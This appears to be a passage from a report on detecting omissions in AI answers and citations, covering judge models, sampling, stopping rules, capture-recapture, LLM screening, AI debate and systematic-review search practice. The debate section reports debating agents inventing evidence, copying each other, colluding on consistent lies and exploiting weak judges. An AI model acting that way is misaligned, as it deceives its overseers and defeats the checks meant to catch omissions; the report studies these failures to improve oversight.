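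Neither rewording the prompt nor optimizing it with software produced a usable detector under the original settings. More time to reason raised one simple prompt's score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the notes. Using a Gemini model as the judge also helped. With one of the completeness prompts, it scored 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on other errors, and it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of complete ones. The size of the gap depends on the model and its settings, but omissions remained harder to detect in both cases.

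Other studies have mostly found the same. Fox and colleagues report that Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) tested a clinical judge in three languages and found it about half as responsive to deletions as to changes. They also cite a mental-health study by Hussain and colleagues (2026) that found the opposite, which they attribute to a different task and measure. Their explanation may be right, but the conflicting result is a reason not to assume that judges respond less to deletions in every kind of text.

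### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues had more success when they stopped asking whether anything was missing. Their method has several steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge checks whether each fact is present in the note.
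4. Another check looks again for any fact that the judge reported missing.
5. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

This has the judge check whether a note contains each specific fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, instead of asking it what is missing. The method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told a model to list the facts and check each one, with enough room to reason, did better at detection, flagging 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods improved greatly on the earlier judges but still missed most of the flawed notes.

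The list accounts for only part of the improvement. In a test on 131 notes with omissions, giving a list of facts to a judge that produced a single overall score raised its result from 0.57 to 0.63. Having it give a separate verdict on each fact raised the result to 0.79. An overall score easily hides a single omission. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so a threshold on the average can barely separate them. Similarly, an answer that covered 37 of 38 important points about a drug would have an excellent average even if the missing point was a fatal side effect.

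The results call for caution, partly because the researchers built the test notes from lists of facts, which may favor a method that makes similar lists. A separate list-based method with different prompts reached 0.80 on the same notes, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. The lead author also works for Composo, which uses a similar kind of AI judge in its own evaluations. The physician who sided with the new method on all ten disputed notes was also an author, but didn't know which judge had reached which verdict.

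The rates also changed on real notes from three commercial scribes. The step-by-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found no problem. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the review missed. Either way, an AI company couldn't assume that the false-alarm rate from the original test would hold for its own product.

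Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit from checking items individually. GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when it judged words one at a time against a mechanical rule, but only 0.67 when it had to list every matching word at once. With reasoning enabled, its listing score rose to 0.98, and the gap almost disappeared, probably because reasoning let the model apply the rule to each word before answering.

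Reasoning helped less reliably when no short rule defined the right answers. The researchers asked models to write tests that would accept every correct solution to a programming problem. Reasoning reduced the gap between judging solutions and writing such tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but it didn't help GPT-5.1. Citing every relevant passage seems closer to the programming case, because no simple rule identifies all the passages that bear on whether drug X reduces relapse.

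Asking the same model repeatedly isn't a dependable substitute. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models the same question ten times, but the pooled answers contained at most 55% of the correct items. When the models filtered their own suggestions, the final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

The bigger limitation for AI citations is that someone has to produce a complete list first. Fox and colleagues could do this well because each list came from one consultation. When checked against human-written lists, their extraction method recovered 646 of 650 facts. A list of the evidence about drug X would have to come from 10,000 passages. If the search found only 10 of the 20 relevant ones, the list would cover only those 10, and an answer that cited them all would pass. Listing the evidence first can therefore show which retrieved passages an answer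 left out, but not which relevant passages the search missed.

Yin identifies the same problem in a system called Safe, which uses the proof checker Lean to verify a language model's reasoning. Lean checks that each proof establishes its statement. But a language model writes the statements and selects the cases they cover, so a missing case can go unnoticed even if every proof is correct.

A list from an independent source avoids some of this risk. In a small study of fictional medical cases, Yin used the Alvarado score, an established rule for suspected appendicitis that requires eight pieces of information. A program could identify which were missing and calculate the range of possible scores. For one confident diagnosis, the range was 3 to 8, too wide to justify a firm conclusion. The program could detect the gap because doctors, rather than the model under review, had decided what information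 was necessary.

### Human reviewers

People don't seem to have the same selective difficulty with omissions, although the evidence is limited. According to Fox and colleagues, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The similar rates are encouraging, but human review still missed most of the errors.

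Two other studies cited by Fox and colleagues tested human reviewers. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions (Bedi and colleagues, 2026). Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught an average of 61.8%, with individual rates from 42% to 92% (Shen and colleagues, 2026). A missing word is easier to spot than a missing fact because the sentence around it may no longer make sense.

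These figures don't show that people are better than current models. The best method from Fox and colleagues caught 36.9% of notes with omissions, slightly above the range for Biro's physicians, but the two studies used different texts and errors. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the same notes, so there is no direct comparison.

The human studies also concern fairly short texts. A physician reviewing a message may know from experience that it should mention an allergy or a warning sign. The doctor asking about drug X might expect an answer to mention side effects, but wouldn't know from medical training that 6 passages in a corpus of 10,000 report that the drug didn't work.

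## How can missed passages be found or estimated?

A checker can learn something about what an answer left out without reading the whole corpus. To see how much, suppose a new answer about drug X cites all 20 relevant passages, but the checker doesn't know whether any of the 9,980 uncited passages are also relevant.

### Sampling the uncited passages

The simplest method is an elusion test. Elusion is the share of the passages set aside as irrelevant that are actually relevant. Lawyers use this measure more than anyone else, according to Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. The checker reads a random sample of the uncited passages and counts the relevant ones. If the answer cited every relevant passage, the count will be zero.

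Suppose the sample has 300 passages. Any particular uncited passage has a 300/9,980, or 3%, chance of being in it. If the answer had missed K relevant passages, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be approximately:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − 300/9,980)^K

This chance is 5.0% when K is 98 and falls below 5% when K is larger. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of 300 therefore still allows about 98 misses:

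passage recall ≥ 20 ÷ (20 + 98) = 17%

The same result sounds much better, but is misleading, when stated in terms of elusion: at least 99% of the uncited passages are irrelevant. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) explains that recall depends on how many relevant passages remain, not just on their share of the remainder. If the remainder is large, 1% of it can outnumber everything the search found.

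To show a recall of at least 80%, the checker must rule out 6 or more misses, because 20/25 is exactly 80%. The sample size n must satisfy:

(1 − n/9,980)^6 ≤ 0.05

n ≥ 9,980 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) ≈ 3,920

At one minute per passage, that takes 65 hours, while checking the 20 citations takes 20 minutes. Higher targets require reading more passages, up to nearly the whole corpus.

| Recall to be shown | Misses allowed | Clean sample needed |
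|---|---|---|
| 17% | 98 | 300 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,330 |
| 80% | 5 | 3,920 |
| 90% | 2 | 6,300 |
| 95% | 1 | 7,750 |
| 100% | 0 | 9,480 |

A small sample also often fails to reveal a bad answer. The original answer cited 4 passages and missed 16. A sample of 300 would contain none of those 16 about 61% of the time, and none of the 6 contrary passages about 83% of the time.

These figures hold only if the checker recognizes every relevant passage in the sample. If the checker recognized only three-quarters of them, a clean sample of 300 would allow about 131 misses instead of 98. Passages that matter only in combination are even harder to detect by sampling, because only about one in 1,100 samples of 300 would contain both halves of a given pair, such as the notice about faulty batches and the report of a trial that used one.

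The number of missed passages is hard to estimate because relevant passages are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that the sample size needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to the share of documents that are relevant. If 1% are relevant, the sample might need 38,500 documents. In the drug X corpus, only 0.2% are relevant.

### Deciding when to stop searching

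People who screen documents for research reviews and lawsuits often use active learning. A person judges some documents, and a model learns from those judgments and suggests which to read next. Most of the relevant documents turn up early, so reviewers can save time if they know when to stop. An AI agent that searches repeatedly must also decide when to stop.

One common stopping rule is to estimate the total number of relevant documents from a small sample at the start. *When to stop reviewing*, a study of stopping rules in the screening program ASReview, gives the example of a reviewer who finds 5 relevant studies in a sample of 100 and infers that the full set of 10,000 contains 500. It warns that such estimates are imprecise. For drug X, a sample of 100 would contain none of the 20 relevant passages about 82% of the time, and the reviewer would then estimate that the total was zero.

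Another common rule is to stop screening after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested both rules on 21 datasets from completed reviews, with a target recall of 95%. The initial-sample rule missed the target in about 40% of runs, and stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row missed it in 39%.

Their alternative is a statistical test:

1. Screen documents in the order that the model suggests until relevant ones become rare.
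2. Calculate the smallest number of remaining relevant documents that would put recall below the target.
3. Read a random sample of the remaining documents.
4. Calculate the chance of finding so few relevant documents if that number remained.
5. Stop if the chance is below 5%, and otherwise keep reading.

For drug X with a target of 80%, the number in the second step is 6, which gives the sample of 3,920. In the experiments, this test missed its target in 3.3% of runs. A variant that treats the most recently screened documents as a random sample missed it in 1% of runs. But the two versions saved only 15% and 17% of the reading on average, while stopping after 50 irrelevant documents saved 41%.

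Callaghan and Müller-Hansen give an example of why the extra reading is needed. One dataset had 5,999 documents, of which 47 were relevant. When the reviewer had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were still unread, and the test had to rule out that 3 or more of these were relevant. By the formula above, that takes a sample of about 3,200 with no relevant documents in it. Another dataset had 240 relevant documents, so at the same level of recall the test had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 unread documents, which takes a sample of about 700 with none relevant.

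Repeating a test until it succeeds makes an inadequate search more likely to pass by luck. Lewis and colleagues describe "accept on zero", in which reviewers stop if a sample of the unread documents contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they add the relevant documents they found to the model's training data, search further and draw a new sample. If an inadequate search has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that their method doesn't formally correct for repeated testing, although their experiments suggest that the omission makes little practical difference.

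Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. An assessor first reads documents at random until the sample contains a chosen number of relevant ones. A separate main search then stops when it has found a set number of those known documents. If there are 14, a search with recall below 80% would have at most a 4.4% chance (0.8^14) of having found them all, so finding all 14 shows a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. A sample of 13 would be too small, because 0.8^13 is 5.5%. With larger samples, the search can miss some of the known documents and still provide the same assurance, for example by finding 21 of 22, 28 of 30 or 135 of 158.

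This rule is practical when relevant documents are fairly common. For drug X, an assessor reading at random would have to read about 6,700 of the 10,000 passages on average to find 14 of the 20 relevant ones, so it would be simpler to read them all.

Reviewers have been slow to adopt statistical stopping rules or to report the rules they use. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software excluded studies that no person had screened. Fifty-seven didn't state their stopping rule, and only 7 discussed the possible biases or limitations. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reports that researchers haven't agreed on which rule to use.

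### Planted passages

Writing relevant passages takes less work than finding them at random. A checker could add 14 invented passages about drug X to a copy of the corpus, ask the question and count how many of them the answer cites. By the same arithmetic, citing all 14 would suggest a recall of at least 80%.

But the arithmetic is valid only if the planted passages are as hard to find as the real ones. Lewis and colleagues can assume this because their known documents are a random selection of the real ones. Invented passages are likely to be easier to find. Suppose a system finds every passage that mentions relapse and no others, and 14 of the 20 real passages mention it. If the checker mentions relapse in every planted passage, the system will find them all, although its real recall is 70%. The checker could write harder passages, but would need to know which kinds the system tends to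 miss.

Planting passages can also change the correct answer. If the 14 invented passages all report that drug X doesn't work, the contrary evidence grows from 6 passages to 20 and outweighs the 14 real passages in favor. The doctor should also never receive an answer based on invented trials, so the tested answer isn't the one the doctor will read. Planted passages are therefore better for comparing systems, as Laban and colleagues do with invented document collections, than for certifying a particular answer.

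Checkers can avoid the problem of invented evidence by using real passages they already know about, perhaps from a specialist's files. These passages may be unusually easy to find, since someone has already found them. Errors in the list of known passages also matter. Lewis and colleagues point out that if a search must find every known document, a single wrongly labeled one can have large consequences.

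### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples of it. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from a register, as *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* does for salmonella. A checker could use it to estimate how many relevant passages a corpus contains.

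Suppose one search finds 15 relevant passages about drug X, a second finds 12, and 9 appear in both. The first search found 9 of the second search's 12 passages, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the relevant passages, its 15 passages imply a total of 15/0.75, or 20:

estimated total = 15 × 12 ÷ 9 = 20

The two searches found 18 different passages between them (15 + 12 − 9), so both missed an estimated 2. The salmonella study uses a version called Chapman's formula, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end. Here it gives 16 × 13/10 − 1, or 19.8 passages in total.

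This takes far less work than reading thousands of passages, but the two searches must be independent, meaning that a passage missed by one is no less likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose the corpus contains another 20 relevant passages that never use the word "relapse", and both searches depend on that word. The counts would still be 15, 12 and 9, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 40. The checker would believe that the searches had found 90% of the relevant passages when they had found 45%.

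The estimate can be too low even if each search has some chance of finding every passage. Suppose 10 prominent passages each have a 90% chance of turning up in each search, and 30 obscure ones each have a 20% chance. Each search would find about 15 passages, and about 9 would appear in both. The estimate would be about 24 instead of 40.

Searches that specialize in different passages cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one search finds the 14 passages in favor of drug X and the other finds the 6 against it, their results don't overlap. Chapman's formula then gives 15 × 7/1 − 1 = 104 passages, although the searches have found all 20.

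Different screening methods can miss the same relevant papers. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of screening papers for a review of research. All four excluded the same 209 records (18.5% of the benchmark), so nobody checked the full texts of those papers. GPT-5.4 later kept 13 of the 209. On a second look, 11 were clearly outside the review's scope, and only 2 should have gone forward for a full reading. Comparing the original four methods with one another could not have revealed those 2 papers, because all four had excluded them.

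Estimates of missed passages also depend on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues used two capture-recapture models to estimate how many articles were missing from each of two medical reviews. The models gave 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other. Because the estimates are this uncertain, capture-recapture is more useful for detecting that a search is incomplete than for confirming that it is complete.

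### Pooled judgments

Search researchers have long used pooling to build lists of relevant documents. They run several systems on the same question, combine the top results from each, and have assessors judge only those results. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) describes this as an acceptable compromise because judging every document is not feasible.

The compromise is to treat unjudged documents as irrelevant. Suppose three systems produce a pool that contains only 12 of the 20 relevant passages about drug X. An answer that cites those 12 would have a measured recall of 100%, although its true recall is 60%. An answer that cites all 20 would get the same recall score but a lower precision score, because the 8 passages that the original systems missed would count as irrelevant.

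This bias is worse when the systems in the pool resemble one another. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian search dataset, pooled 20 documents per query from three systems that differed only in how they represented the documents. The paper warns that pooling may miss relevant documents and favor the systems that contributed to the pool. Annotators could also suggest relevant documents themselves, which provides some protection.

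*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured the bias by removing one family of search models at a time and treating the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 8 pairs of systems on one of four datasets and 10 pairs on another. It reversed one pair on the third and none on the fourth, where different families found more of the same documents. Having a language model judge each newly retrieved document removed all 19 reversals.

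That remedy makes the comparison fairer to new systems, but the pool still contains only what some system has retrieved. If no system links the notice about faulty batches to relapse, the notice never enters the pool, so no assessor sees it. Recall measured against a pool is therefore relative to the relevant passages that the contributing systems retrieved between them.

### Having a model read everything

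In a closed corpus, a language model can judge every passage, so finding the relevant ones doesn't depend on search. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports the cost of having models screen the titles and abstracts of papers for 24 reviews. At those rates, judging 10,000 passages of similar length would cost about $80 with Qwen 3.6 Plus and $380 with Claude Opus 4.7. A person who spent 89 seconds on each, the average in an earlier study by the same group, would need about 250 hours.

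The error rates are much less settled. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had models screen 790 references for a medical review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. With 100 references per prompt, GPT-5 identified 97% of the relevant ones and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified all of them. GPT-5 also wrongly accepted 2% of the irrelevant ones, a rate that would mean about 200 false alarms on drug X.

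Huotala and colleagues found far worse results. On a 5% sample of their data, eight newer models missed an average of 59% of the relevant papers. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 62% and GPT-5.5 missed 59%, while the much older GPT-4o missed 36%. The newer models were often more selective, which improved their precision but lowered their recall.

The subject matter probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The medical review had clear criteria, such as whether a study was a randomized trial. Some of the software engineering criteria were ambiguous or impossible to judge from an abstract, and the share of relevant papers missed ranged from 18% to 85% across reviews, which is a wider range than across models. The medical result may also be too favorable, because it comes from a single review that the models might have seen in training, and because the researchers relabeled five references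 as irrelevant after a model had consistently rejected them and two human reviewers agreed.

An intermediate figure appears in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which cites a meta-analysis of 15 screening models. On average they recognized 81% of relevant records. If errors are independent, these rates have very different consequences for the 20 passages about drug X:

| Share of relevant passages recognized | Expected number found | Chance of finding all 20 |
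|---|---|---|
| 97% (GPT-5, medical review) | 19.4 | 54% |
| 81% (meta-analysis) | 16.2 | 1.5% |
| 41% (newer models, software engineering) | 8.2 | Almost zero |

A checker can't assume that a good result on one corpus will hold on another. The only direct way to find out is to have people judge a sample of the passages that the model rejected, and the arithmetic of the elusion test applies again. Running a second model may help less than expected. Huotala and colleagues found that models' decisions agreed closely, with an average score of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that agreement must concern obviously irrelevant papers, but models that agree so often are also likely to share some mistakes.

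Putting more references in each prompt saves money but can make a model miss relevant ones. When Fagerberg and colleagues increased the number of references per prompt from 200 to 400, the share of relevant references that GPT-5 mini identified fell from 88% to 48%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still identified 98% of the relevant references when it received all 790 references in one prompt.

Even with these errors, exhaustive screening is the most practical of these methods for a corpus of 10,000 passages, because it can find the missing passages, not just estimate how many there are.

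### A challenge from an opponent

A developer could reward an opponent for finding an omission instead of asking a checker to search the corpus. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes training two AI agents to argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their simplest example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob can win by suggesting somewhere better. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best one at the start, and the judge never has to consider the full list.

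Since one omitted passage is enough to refute a claim of completeness, a challenge could work as follows:

1. The answering model declares its corpus and its citations.
2. The opponent searches the corpus and submits one uncited passage.
3. A program confirms that the passage appears in the corpus word for word.
4. The judge decides whether the passage is relevant.
5. The opponent wins if it is, and the answering model wins if it isn't or if the opponent submits nothing.

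The judge reads one passage instead of 9,980. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the size of the computation. For example, naming one passage out of 10,000 takes only 14 bits. But debate reduces only the judge's work. A debater still has to find the missing passage, and the proof assumes debaters with unlimited abilities.

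Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. This shows that a judge can do well with very little of the evidence, but both debaters could see the whole image. The equivalent for drug X would be an opponent that had read and understood all 10,000 passages.

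A successful challenge shows that the answer is incomplete, provided the judge is right about the passage. When a challenge fails, the strength of the evidence that the answer is complete depends on how good the opponent is at finding omissions. Suppose the checker starts with a 50% chance that the answer omits something. If the opponent would find an omission in 90% of incomplete answers, its failure reduces that chance to about 9%, but if it would find one in only 20%, its failure reduces the chance to about 44%. An opponent that relies only on the same search as the answering model may have almost no chance of finding what that model missed, so its failure would provide almost no evidence that the answer is complete.

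When two agents debate whether an answer has omitted relevant passages, the opponent should have a different search method, more time or access to a specialist's files. This conflicts with the original debate design. Irving and colleagues want the two agents to be about equally strong, because a much stronger agent could tell lies that the other can't refute, and they suggest using the same model for both. That is reasonable for a debate about an argument that both agents can see, but in a search for omissions it gives them the same blind spots.

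The judge can also fail. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that the challenger easily swayed a weakened judge, although letting the first debater reply partly made up for this. An opponent could exploit such a judge by presenting a marginal passage as a serious omission. If the rule used Rule 401's low threshold for relevance, the opponent could nearly always win without exaggerating. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) found that some debaters invented evidence and others largely copied each other instead of checking independently. Matching quotations exactly, as in the third step above, catches invented passages but not copied judgments.

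The most serious failure is cooperation between the agents, and copying is a mild form of it. If both agents do better when the judge accepts the answer, the opponent has a reason to keep quiet about an omission. Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both agents for appearing honest, since the agents could collude on consistent lies. They also worry that training could weaken an opponent without any collusion. Once both agents are usually honest, they may lose the ability to point out flaws, and one could then return to lying and win for a while.

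A developer could test the opponent by deleting citations from some complete-looking answers and counting how often it notices. An opponent that rarely catches the deletions is too weak or isn't trying. A high score doesn't show that the opponent can find passages the answering model would miss, because the answering model had already found every deleted passage.

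## How do systematic reviews search for all the evidence?

A systematic review tries to find every study that meets criteria set in advance, and uses those studies to answer a specific question. The best-known producer is Cochrane, a nonprofit network of researchers, health professionals and patients. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Chapter I* of the *Cochrane Handbook*, trace its origins to Archie Cochrane's complaint that the medical profession had no regularly updated summary of all the relevant randomized trials. Many reviews end with a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into one estimate, so leaving out a study can change the answer.

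### From protocol to report

Reviewers begin by publishing a protocol that states the question, the criteria that a study must meet, the sources they will search and the methods they will use. In *Chapter III* of the same handbook, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) describe the protocol as a public record that exists before the reviewers fully know the results. For drug X, the protocol might accept any randomized trial in adults that lasted at least six months. If the reviewers later found that most of the contrary trials lasted less than a year, and raised the minimum to a year, a reader could see the change by comparing the review with its protocol. Cochrane also expects reviewers to explain such changes in a separate section.

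Cochrane's *Searching for studies* requires reviewers to search the databases MEDLINE, Embase (if they have access to it) and CENTRAL, Cochrane's own register of controlled trials. Reviewers must also search trial registers, where relevant, and check the reference lists of the studies they include. It is "highly desirable", but not mandatory, to look for dissertations and conference abstracts and to ask researchers and organizations about unpublished work.

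Reviewers design each search to "maximize sensitivity whilst striving for reasonable precision". Sensitivity is another name for recall. A typical MEDLINE search has one group of terms for the condition, one for the treatment and one for the type of study:

(relapse OR recurrence) AND (drug X OR its brand names) AND (randomized OR placebo)

Adding terms with OR broadens a search, while adding them with AND narrows it. The search would miss a record that mentions drug X and a placebo but neither "relapse" nor "recurrence", even if the full paper reported how many patients relapsed. Reviewers reduce this risk by adding synonyms, spelling variants and the subject headings that the database assigns to each paper. They avoid the operator NOT because it can remove relevant records. They have to rerun the search if it is more than 12 months old when the review is due to be published.

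Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* then requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study meets the criteria. Reviewers usually screen titles and abstracts first, a step for which Cochrane only recommends two people, and then read the full text of whatever remains. They can't exclude a study merely because it reports its results in an unusable form. They also group all the reports of one trial and count them as a single study, but keep the secondary reports for information about the trial's design and conduct. Cochrane in effect requires reviewers to include every distinct piece of evidence rather than every passage.

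Most reviewers follow a separate guideline when they write up the review. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, set out what a report should contain, and Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA-S*, extend the list for literature searches. A Cochrane review includes the exact search strategy for every database and a diagram of how many records remained at each stage. For drug X, the figures in the diagram might be:

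| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records from all searches | 1,200 |
| Duplicates removed | 200 |
| Titles and abstracts screened | 1,000 |
| Excluded on title or abstract | 940 |
| Full texts read | 60 |
| Excluded after full reading | 42 |
| Reports included | 18 |

Suppose 20 relevant reports exist, the searches missed one, and the screeners wrongly rejected another because of its abstract. The diagram shows neither loss. The first report was never among the 1,200 records, and the second is one of the 940, for which Cochrane requires only a total. Reviewers do have to list excluded studies that readers might have expected to find, with a reason for each. A specialist who remembers a particular trial can therefore look it up and dispute the reason.

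This lets readers audit the process. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, full reporting should let users judge how trustworthy a review is and let others replicate or update it. But Cumpston and colleagues warn that "good reporting cannot improve poor conduct". Full reporting also can't prove that the reviewers missed nothing, and none of Cochrane's search standards requires an estimate of how many studies they missed.

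Many reviews are hard to audit. The same chapter cites a survey by Nguyen and colleagues of 300 reviews from November 2020. At least a fifth didn't give the years their search covered, and fewer than half provided information about a protocol or registration. Cochrane's own reviews reported more than the others but made up only 3% of the sample.

### Studies that reviewers miss

Mistakes in search strategies are common. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) examined 137 searches of PubMed, the free interface to MEDLINE, from reviews published in January 2018. It found at least one error in 92.7% of the searches and an error that could lower recall in 78.1%. Just over half lacked synonyms, about half lacked variants of a word, such as its plural, and 9.4% used a subject heading without also retrieving papers filed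 under its narrower headings.

These figures don't show how many relevant studies the reviews lost. A paper that one faulty search missed might have turned up in another database or a reference list. On the other hand, the sample left out the least transparent reviews. Of 353 reviews that had searched PubMed, 216 did not give a PubMed strategy that the researchers could reproduce.

Searching only one database is riskier still. *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews*, a 2010 paper, cites a study in which MEDLINE searches missed 30% to 80% of published randomized trials on average. Trials have become easier to find in MEDLINE since 1994, so those figures probably overstate the problem today. But coverage still varies by medical specialty, and Frandsen, Moos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Supplementary databases increased literature search coverage beyond PubMed and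 Embase* that searching only a few databases can miss relevant studies.

Screeners also miss relevant studies. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform, in which each participant received a batch of 100 abstracts. At that rate, two screeners who made independent mistakes and kept every abstract that either of them accepted would miss only 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%, of relevant studies. The real figure is likely to be higher, because an abstract vague enough to mislead one person may well mislead the other.

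*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Ford and colleagues repeated eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed 22 eligible trials between them. The reviews had also wrongly included 35 trials and made 80 errors in copying data. Correcting all these mistakes changed the result by at least 10% in 5 of 16 meta-analyses, and changed whether the result was statistically significant in 4 of the 16. It isn't clear how much the missing trials contributed to these changes.

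Hamilton and colleagues repeated ten reviews on a range of health topics. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, reran the published searches with the original date limits. The number of records differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches for one specialist and 21 of 43 for the other. The two specialists' record counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches, although both used the same published strategies. Typical causes were typing errors and search settings that the reviewers hadn't reported.

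The conclusions of the ten reviews held up better. After the team corrected its own mistakes, five of the meta-analyses still differed from the original by more than 10%, but none changed direction or statistical significance. Two did when the team made different choices about uncertain data. This is only moderately reassuring about missed studies, because the people who repeated the meta-analyses worked from the papers that the original reviewers had included or listed as excluded, so they could not find trials that the original search had missed.

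### Results that no search can find

A perfect search of published work can still give a biased picture, because researchers and companies don't publish everything. Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Researchers may also publish a trial but leave out some of the outcomes they measured.

Suppose each of the 20 relevant passages about drug X reports a different trial, but researchers ran 28 trials. The drug reduced relapse in 14 of them, and all 14 were published in journals. It didn't reduce relapse in the other 14, and only 6 of those were published. An answer that cited all 20 passages would have a passage recall of 100%, but it would show 70% of trials favoring the drug, when the true share is 50%.

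Registers can reveal part of this problem. If all 28 trials had been on a register, a reviewer could compare it with the published papers and see that 8 trials had no published results. The reviewer still wouldn't know what those trials found, but could work out that the share of trials favoring the drug was between 50% (14/28), if all 8 had failed, and 79% (22/28), if all 8 had succeeded. Reviewers sometimes get the missing results by asking the researchers, or by using the unpublished reports that drug companies write about their trials.

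Without a register, reviewers have to look for indirect signs that results are missing. One way is to use a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If the small studies with unfavorable results seem to be missing, someone may have suppressed them, though small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons. Cumpston and colleagues also point reviewers to ROB-ME, a tool for judging how much missing results might bias a combined result, though it can't recover those results.

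Unreported outcomes are also why Cochrane discourages reviewers from excluding a trial just because it reports no outcome of interest. The researchers may have measured relapse without reporting it. An AI system that searched for passages about relapse would discard such a trial, and the doctor would never learn that there was a result to ask for.

### Language models as screeners

Language models can now do much of the screening. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced otto-SR, a system that selects studies and extracts their data. In the main test, on 32,357 records from five completed reviews, the system found 96.7% of the relevant studies and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones. Graduate-level researchers following the usual two-person procedure found 81.7% and rejected 98.1%, according to the paper's revised version.

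The comparison treated the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so if those reviewers had wrongly rejected an eligible study, accepting it would have counted as an error for otto-SR. The human screeners may also have known less about the subjects than the people who wrote the reviews. Even so, otto-SR's advantage of 15 percentage points in recall is large, and it came with almost no increase in false alarms.

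The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which involved 146,276 records. Cao reported at a conference in 2026 that this took two days, compared with roughly 12 work-years by conventional methods. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64, and it wrongly excluded no studies in most of the reviews. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, since the team was also updating the reviews. After people checked the system's work, the new evidence made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed its significance in one.

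Other recent results are more mixed:

- *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* compared models with people on 800 records from 23 Cochrane reviews. The best model found every relevant record and the best person found 77.5%. The researchers had balanced this set between relevant and irrelevant records, so precision would be much lower on the results of a real search.
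- In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026), Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. The smallest review had just 20 eligible studies, so one missed study lowered recall by 5 points.
- *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) tested 515 prompts with open models on four reviews that the models couldn't have seen in training. On average, the models found 83.6% of the relevant papers and rejected only 36.6% of the irrelevant ones.

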